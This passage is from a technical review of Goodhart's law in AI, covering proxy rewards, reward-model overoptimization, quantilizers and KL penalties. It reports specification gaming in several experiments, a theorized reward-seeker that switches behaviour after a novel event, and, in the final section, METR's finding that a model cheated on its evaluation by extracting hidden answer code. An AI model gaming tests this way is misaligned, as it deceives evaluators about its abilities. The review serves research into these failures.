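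They also prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. This can be harmless. Suppose two attributes, a and b, can add up to at most 10, and either can go negative. If the true value is a + b, like the money in two bank accounts with free overdrafts, optimizing a proxy that counts only a will overdraw b, but the total stays at 10.

Now suppose the true value is 2 − 2⁻ᵃ − 2⁻ᵇ. Each extra unit of an attribute then adds half as much value as the one before, and each lost unit removes twice as much. An even split is worth 1.94. Maximizing a alone gives 1.0 if the floor for b is 0, −30 if the floor is −5, and −1,022 if it is −10.

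The theorem covers both cases. Omitting an attribute can lower the true value without limit if moving the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. The loss then happens whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever search method the AI uses. It doesn't happen with the bank accounts because money can move between them indefinitely without making anyone worse off.

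People can prevent the loss by repeatedly updating the proxy as the AI optimizes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the AI reaches the true optimum if each new proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resource, and if the AI leaves all other attributes unchanged. In the example, a proxy for revenue and diversity moves both to 5, and a proxy for engagement and well-being then does the same. This is difficult because the AI has to avoid changing attributes that nobody has described to it.

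### Weighting every attribute wrongly

According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Neth reviewed this model in 2026 and found it insightful but limited, because it covers only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. Neth suggested that a designer could instead use a proxy that responds to every attribute but combines them more simply than people do. Following this suggestion, the paper studies proxies that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates.

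Its definition of an optimizer doesn't specify a search method. An optimizer is any process that takes a starting distribution over options, a target objective and an amount of power, and produces a new distribution, provided that:

- with no power, the distribution stays the same;
- more power never lowers the average target score;
- as power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to options with scores as close to the maximum as we like, and the average score approaches the maximum too.

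One way to do this is to multiply each option's probability by e^(k × score), where k is the power, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper calls a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer that targets it eventually drives the average true value to its minimum, whatever the starting distribution, as long as that distribution gives every region of options some probability.

When a proxy has the wrong trade-offs between attributes, the result of optimizing it depends on the frontier, the set of options where no attribute can rise without another falling. When the attributes have limited ranges, optimizing some proxy of this kind lowers the true value to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier has a true value that low.

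In the recommendation example, the worst point on the frontier puts everything into one attribute and has a true value of 10, half the maximum. Moderate errors in the proxy's weights do less harm. If the proxy gives each of the other three attributes half the weight of revenue, the true value at its optimum is 18.9, and if it gives them a tenth, the true value is 12.8.

Optimizing a proxy that rewards all four attributes cannot lead to the worst option, where all four are 0, because raising any of them would increase the proxy's score. The paper finds that trade-off errors can lead to the worst possible outcome only if the set of feasible options has an unusual shape.

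### A spike that tests miss

A proxy with the wrong trade-offs may disagree with people about many ordinary options, so testers have a chance to notice. The paper also considers proxies that pass a strict test. Options are points in a cube of any dimension, like the settings of a board of dials, and their true value varies continuously between 0 and 1. A proxy passes if it has less than a β chance of being off by more than α on a random test option. The paper proves that for any true objective, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are.

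The proof copies the true objective and adds a spike at its worst point. For example, let the true value of a setting of 100 dials be its distance from the centre of the cube divided by 5, so the centre scores 0 and the corners score 1. We can build the proxy as follows:

1. Copy the true value, but trim it to between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no ordinary option gets a perfect score.
2. Within a distance of just under 0.5 from the centre, replace the copy with a cone that rises to 1 at the centre itself.
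3. Add a small dip to 0 at one corner, so that the proxy still uses the full range of scores.

The centre is now the proxy's only maximum and the worst option. In three dimensions, a ball of that size fills about half of the cube, so testers would notice the spike immediately. In 100 dimensions, a billion random tests would have about a 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ chance of hitting it. The spike rises from 0.1 to 1 over half the width of the cube, so requiring the proxy to be fairly smooth wouldn't rule it out.

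With a finite list of options, a single scoring error can be enough to make a proxy catastrophic. If people consider no option perfect, a proxy can give the worst option a perfect score and still score all the others correctly. But if people consider many options perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to score every one of them too low, because otherwise an optimizer might choose one of them. A proxy therefore needs more errors to be catastrophic when many options fully satisfy the goal.

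The spike also matters only if the optimizer can find it. A search that climbs from a random setting of the dials moves away from the centre and ends near a corner, where the true value is close to its maximum. The definition of an optimizer excludes such a search because it requires the optimizer to reach the highest scores eventually, which real systems might never do.

The earlier bound of 2ε on the loss doesn't apply here, because it requires the proxy to be within ε of the true value on every option, which a sampling test can't establish.

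The paper that introduces the spike describes its proxy as "not particularly natural" and says that most natural proxies that passed a strict test would probably serve people well. Estimating how likely a catastrophic proxy is would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training produces. The paper suggests one that favours simple functions, since trained networks tend to be simple, but the probabilities would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity. Adversarial examples show that training leaves small regions of error that a search can find, but they do not show that the highest-scoring option is terrible.

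*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a less contrived failure, in which a proxy slightly rewards something that is only a means to an end. Suppose someone has to save for 100 days to afford each holiday, and a holiday is worth M points. The proxy also gives M points for a holiday, but adds M/20 for each day on which the person has enough money for one. Taking holidays earns about M/100 a day, while never spending the money earns M/20 a day, so the proxy's optimum is to save forever. The error of M/20 is small compared with the value of a holiday, but it is five times the best daily average anyone can achieve, so the 2ε bound doesn't rule out this failure.

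### Two proxies with the same correlation

These examples place the errors deliberately. Other researchers treat the error as random and study how the average true value changes as selection gets stronger. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use this approach in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* to study the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that whether the saying holds depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution.

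Suppose the true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two proxies measure it with errors that are independent of it and have a standard deviation of 0.87. One proxy's error is normal, and the other's follows the 1/x³ power law from earlier. Both proxies have a correlation of 0.76 with the true value, so they look equally good on ordinary options. The table gives the average true value among the options that each proxy scores highest.

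| Options kept | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

When the error is normally distributed, an option with a very high score usually has both a high true value and a large error. The true value accounts for 57% of the proxy's variance, so on average it makes up 57% of the score, however high the score is. When the error follows a power law, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, as with the sums of power-law components, so the highest-scoring options have ordinary true values.

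*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the average true value of the selected options returns to its ordinary level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

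Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If the two are jointly normal and a is greater than b, the average true value of options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This expression has the same sign as the ordinary correlation between the proxy and the true value. So if the two are jointly normal, a proxy that is useful on ordinary options stays useful at the extremes.

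The proxy does become less informative within the top group. In the table's normal example, its correlation with the true value falls from 0.76 overall to about 0.2 among the top one in a million options. These options are excellent on average, but the proxy can barely rank them against one another. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the average true value keeps rising.

### High average scores from ordinary behaviour

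Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they usually penalize KL divergence from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when rewards have a heavy tail.

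Suppose the original model's rewards follow the 1/x³ law, so about one output in 10¹⁸ gets a reward above a million. A new model gets such a reward once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 15, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003 nats, because nearly all of its behaviour is unchanged. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 112 nats. If the huge rewards are errors, the new model is no more useful than the old one, despite a much higher average reward and almost no penalty.

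If the true value has no upper bound and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's rewards for random strings and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's rewards for random strings were harder to classify.

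Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would rate highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. By the earlier formula, choosing the best of about 1.7 million samples gives the same divergence.

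These reward models therefore seem to have light tails, which suggests that their errors do too. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and both models are small by 2026 standards. Light tails also don't explain why, in experiments on small reward models, optimizing too hard made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on the true value.

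Designers can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but the cap may introduce a new error. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized equally for all losses beyond the cap, whatever their size.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence between the error and the true value makes a light-tailed proxy fail. The true value is normal with standard deviation 1. When the true value is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. The error averages zero at every true value, and the proxy's overall correlation with the true value is 0.52.

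An option can reach a proxy score of 10 with a true value of 10 and no error, or with a mediocre true value and a large error. The second combination is many orders of magnitude more likely. So as the threshold rises, nearly all the selected options are mediocre, and their average true value never gets far above 1 (the paper gives its limit as 0, but the limit is 1). With independent errors of the same size, the average would keep rising.

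Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where strong selection on the proxy gives worse results than choosing at random. The true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and options with lower true values tend to have larger errors. If the error's tail follows the 1/x³ law, options with proxy scores above 100 have an average true value of about one millionth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call harmful results like this the strong form of Goodhart's law, and use "weak" for cases where further optimization has no benefit but does no harm.

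In this construction, a lighter error tail makes the damage worse. With a tail of 1/x⁵, the average true value at the same threshold would be about 10⁻¹⁰. Large errors would be rarer, but almost all of them would occur where the true value was extremely low. To judge a proxy, a designer therefore has to know which options have the large errors as well as how heavy the error tail is.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from such results that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The two proxies with equal correlations support the claim that this point can't be located in advance, because even the top 10% of options by one proxy are about as good as the top 10% by the other. The paper also treats the strong form of Goodhart's law as the plausible default.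 The theorems don't establish this, because they give opposite results for different distributions of value and error, and nobody has measured those distributions for general-purpose AI systems.

### The bits a safe proxy needs

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about fixed goals measures how much a designer has to tell an AI to make strong optimization safe, in bits of information that the proxy contains about the true objective. A fixed-length message conveying the proxy must have at least that many bits.

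In their simplest case, each possible outcome is independently safe with a small probability s. Each is also attainable with a small probability p, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be. An AI that maximizes the proxy picks the highest-ranked outcome it can attain. For that outcome to be safe with probability v, where v is larger than s, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

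bits. The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence and measures the cost of pointing to safe outcomes.

Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, and we want the result to be safe half the time. The expression in brackets is then about 9 bits. If every outcome is attainable, p is 1 and the bound is also 9 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the bound is 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte. The designer in effect has to rank about a billion outcomes, because the AI may have to go that far down the list to find one it can attain.

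Marklund and colleagues expect the number to be much larger in practice. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they estimate that describing one outcome in full, including all future requests and logs, might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

This bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, like the energies in Derrida's model. But on the switchboard, one short rule gives the value of all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if every group is broad enough to include something attainable, p is 1 again and the bound in our example drops back to 9 bits. How much information a safe proxy needs therefore depends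 on how much structure human values have, which the theorem takes as given.

### How hard to optimize

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law. They start from policies chosen without knowledge of the environment or the true objective, which are useless but harmless. The AI then maximizes λ times the proxy minus its KL divergence from this starting behaviour, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. Optimizing even a proxy with very little information about the true objective can improve on the starting behaviour at some value of λ, provided some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others.

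When λ is tiny, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and the true value under the starting behaviour. A positive covariance means the two tend to agree on ordinary cases. It guarantees that the first small amount of optimization helps, but carries no information about what happens when λ is large.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests quantilizers as one way to limit optimization. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. With the power-law error, choosing from the top 10% gives an average true value of 1.3, compared with 0.03 for the top one in a million. Choosing from the top 10% also makes any kind of option at most ten times as likely as under the baseline, so a quantilizer drawing from random dial settings would hit the spike with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹.

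With the normal error, though, the same caution gives up most of the possible gain, since the top millionth of options has an average true value of 3.7. Goldilocks' Law proves that a helpful amount of optimization exists but doesn't show how to find it. Marklund and colleagues therefore also recommend, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do, that people correct the proxy while the AI is working, as they see where it is leading.

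## How far trained systems are pushed from typical behaviour (2016 to 2026)

Goldilocks' Law does not specify how much optimization is too much for a real system. Researchers who train language models usually measure optimization as the KL divergence from the original model, whose output is the baseline distribution.

Researchers estimate the KL divergence between the original model and the tuned model (the model after further training) by sampling replies from the tuned model and averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. Small shifts in the probability of each token multiply over a whole reply. If the tuned model gives each token it writes a 5% higher probability than the original did, a 200-token reply becomes 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, times as likely, and the KL divergence is 9.8 nats.

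The divergence limits what a tuned model can do reliably. If the original model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its replies, a tuned model that always shows it must diverge from the original by at least ln(1/p) nats. A model tuned to stay within 10 nats therefore cannot always do something that the original did less than about once in 22,000 replies.

A large divergence doesn't always mean strange behaviour, though. Suppose a tuned model ends every reply with the same ten-digit number, which the original would produce once in ten billion replies. The tuned model is 23 nats from the original, even if every other word is the same.

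### Sampling stays close and training can go far

Best-of-n stays close to the original model because its divergence grows only as ln n, where n is the number of samples per question. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, 20 nats takes 1.3 billion, and 100 nats takes 7 × 10⁴³.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so changes accumulate, as they do when we flip one switch at a time. A search that always ends with all 100 switches on reaches that setting within 100 trials, and the distribution of its results is 69 nats (100 × ln 2) from that of coin tosses. Best-of-n would need about 9 × 10²⁹ random settings for an even chance of including the all-on setting.

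Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of how true quality changes during optimization. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the higher-scoring reply in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

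The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over the original model. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gains come faster with a larger α and run out sooner with a larger β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the original model, where its slope is infinite.

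The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level when the divergence is four times as large as at the peak. With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, it would look like this:

| Samples per question | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

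The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so people could optimize against them for longer before quality fell. The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, which let Gao and colleagues predict each proxy's peak score from its size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies barely did better than guessing, and repeating the same data didn't help. Guessing gives 0.693 on the measure of error used. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

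The size of the language model mattered much less, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

### What the peak reveals about the errors

The gold score peaks and then falls. It would keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy's score, if the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to score longer answers higher, and optimization would then produce answers far longer than anybody wants.

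The paper also lists the winning replies to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 replies was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 and the best of 1,000 were the same passage about a tornado, which the proxy rated much higher but the gold model rated at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and scores for a single question can rise and fall like this.

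The tornado passage is a bad answer, but its prose is ordinary. Best-of-n only picks among samples the original model wrote, so it can lower quality without producing anything that looks bizarre. The gold model is also only a stand-in for people, many of whom would prefer the sponge to the pothole in the riddle.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in either score, and for the same loss when quality fell. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A model can change a lot in ways that affect neither score, as with the ten-digit number, and a small, targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

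Their formula also suggests how much designers could gain by correcting the proxy during training. Suppose they divide the total d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the gains from each round add up, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single round. At the d where a single round would peak, two rounds would score 69% higher. The gain can't keep growing indefinitely with k, because the formula stops working for very short rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

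### Newer reward models

The same curve has appeared outside the original experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as a proxy for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as response length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

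The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a pattern practitioners see, in which the training reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. The model's replies become wordy and confident without becoming more helpful.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one using newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 candidate replies each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

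This peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, so it grew very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by about 1, and raising it by another 1 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in ln M fitted almost as well as the square-root rule, explaining 99.0% of the variation instead of 99.2%. On that line, repeating the gain would take only 150 million comparisons, so the data don't settle what would happen with larger datasets. The square-root rule fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies when the preference labels had no noise. With added noise that changed a third of the labels, both rules fitted slightly less well.

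Aouad and colleagues derive their rule from a model much like Derrida's, in which every reply has an independent, normally distributed reward. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and K is the KL divergence, the average gain in true reward can't exceed either of two limits:

- σ√(2K), because a small divergence leaves little room to favour good replies;
- σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and only a fraction p of those are relevant to a new prompt.

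With 10 nats and unlimited data, for instance, the gain is at most 4.5 standard deviations. The second limit follows from the usual formula for the best of many normal draws, since the data can't help choose among replies that the comparisons never covered. K should therefore grow roughly as fast as ln(pM). A smaller K wastes data, and a larger one adds optimization that the data can't reliably guide.

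The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. It assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from the available data, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the average true reward. Real proxies make worse errors. They also generalize from the replies they were trained on to similar ones, which the theory rules out by assuming that the rewards of different replies are independent.

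The experiments also stay close to the original model. Best-of-8,192 is only 8 nats from it. Aouad and colleagues also tried giving more weight to higher-scoring replies in the same pool, which can't go beyond 9 nats. They didn't train a model by reinforcement learning or ask people for preferences. Their results are good evidence about choosing among a model's own replies in 2026, but much weaker evidence about long training runs.

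### Quantilizers

One way to keep an optimizer near the baseline is to have it draw at random from the top fraction q of baseline options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this design, called a quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The baseline might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

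The safety guarantee takes one line to prove. An option in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, and every other option becomes impossible. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. The limit is 100 times the baseline's expected harm when q is 0.01, and a million times when q is one in a million.

In the switchboard example, a random setting blows the fuse about once in seven billion times. All the settings that blow it are near the top of the ranking, so the limit is exact in this case. The second column gives the average score in standard deviations above the mean, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

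| Fraction q | Average score | Limit on harm, compared with the baseline | Chance of blowing the fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 times | 1 in 700 million |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 100 times | 1 in 70 million |
| One in a million | 4.9 | 1 million times | 1 in 7,000 |

Lowering q from one in a hundred to one in a million almost doubles the average score but multiplies the risk by 10,000. At one in seven billion, the quantilizer always blows the fuse.

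The million-fold limit protects against disaster only if the baseline is extremely safe. If one baseline action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q set to one in a million could choose a disaster every time. MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of baseline and do badly when they make repeated choices. One reason is that the limits multiply, so ten choices in a row at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the baseline.

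A system with a modest target might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building one is very unlikely under the baseline. A baseline of human actions meets this condition only as long as people rarely hand their decisions to strong optimizers. Some critics argue that, over a baseline of random strategies, a quantilizer hardly differs from a perfect optimizer limited to strategies with short descriptions. If q is one in a million, about 20 bits would be enough to describe the strategy.

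Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked when the guarantee is the best available. He splits true performance into the proxy's score and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out, and assumes only that the hidden part isn't too bad on average when people demonstrate the task. Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on the hidden part:

- If it can be hugely negative but not hugely positive, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Taylor had proved a version of this.
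- If it can be hugely positive but not hugely negative, either pure optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee.
- If it can be both, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

Quantilizers do worse in the last two cases because they discard most ordinary human behaviour (99% of it when q = 0.01), and the hidden benefits may be in what they discard.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. A car that had to reach a finish line was scored on how far right it went, and the optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and the optimizer made it fall over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

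Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the optimizers in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The guarantee applied only in Pinball. In practice, a quantilizer has only a sample of human play and copies it imperfectly, and the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of selecting the best examples.

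### KL penalties

Developers more often use a KL penalty, a softer restraint under which a model gains from unusual behaviour only if the reward outweighs the penalty. If the original model never does something, no finite reward is enough, because the divergence from the original model would be infinite.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each option can become, while a KL penalty limits only the average log increase in likelihood. Suppose the original model does something harmful once in a million replies. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 10 nats from that model could do it at most 2.2% of the time, but another model with the same divergence could do it 76% of the time. Limiting only the average also allows rare outputs with extreme rewards, which is how heavy-tailed reward errors can make the penalty ineffective.

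Gao and colleagues found little benefit from the penalty in their experiments. It slowed the model's drift, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without it, so stopping training early would have worked as well. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

### An imitator that allows what the person wouldn't do

KL penalties protect us only if the original model is trustworthy. That model is usually trained to imitate people from their writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a model can stay close to such an imitator and still do things those people never would.

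Suppose a clerk never approves an unsigned payment. An imitator trained on a limited number of the clerk's decisions can't rule out approval, so it gives approval a probability of one in a thousand. This is a good imitation, since the KL divergence of the clerk's behaviour from the imitator's is only 0.001 nats. But a reward-seeking system that approves every unsigned payment diverges from the imitator by only 6.9 nats, even though its divergence from the clerk is infinite. KL divergence depends on direction, and training the imitator controls only the clerk's divergence from the imitator.

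Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists even for an ideal imitator, which treats every computer program as a possible description of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that has predicted the person well so far has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until that event occurs, no data can distinguish the two programs, so the longer one gets less weight only because of its length, with each extra bit halving the weight.

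When the event happens, a reward-seeking system can switch to the second kind of behaviour for a one-off penalty of at most the extra length, and then continue indefinitely. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

If the extra instructions take 800 bits, or about 100 characters of code, the limit is 555 nats, which a strict budget for the system's whole lifetime could easily rule out. Spread over a million tokens, though, that is less than 0.0006 nats per token, so a per-token penalty that looks strict may not prevent the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total.

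They also trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. The reward was a second model's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and the imitator was the base version of Mixtral, an open language model. They capped the KL divergence from the imitator at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of penalising it.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the imitator, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little, because the imitator assigned silence a higher probability once earlier turns had been silent, much as a repeated phrase becomes more likely in generated text. With 10 nats, the teacher also became more silent but couldn't stay silent all the time.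 In longer conversations, the 20-nat teacher was silent for an even larger share of its turns.

GPT-3.5 rated the untrained teacher's transcripts better than the 10-nat version's about 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat version's 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in that many would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you".

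The experiment supports part of the argument, that a small budget can allow a large and lasting change if the new behaviour is simple. It doesn't show a system waiting for a new event and then pursuing its reward by any means, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak for that. The reward was also crude. The teacher found a behaviour that was strange for a conversation but simple, like the empty translations that the most exact search found.

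The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action chances of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator rules it out. As long as one of the plausible models is correct, a system within a given distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the person. The resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently, and it would also rule out some useful actions that no person would think of.

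### Cheating on a test of ability

A test of an AI model shows how far a score can depart from what it was meant to measure. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long, in hours, a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

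| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

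The gap between 11 hours and 270 is clear evidence that the score had diverged from the designers' intent, but not that high-dimensional geometry was the cause. METR's figures don't include how often the model cheated before reinforcement learning, or how far training had moved it from its original behaviour. Reading the answer from a hidden file is also an ordinary way to cheat. The cheating may have been common from the start, or training may have rewarded it directly, and either would explain it without appeal to a rare point in a high-dimensional space.
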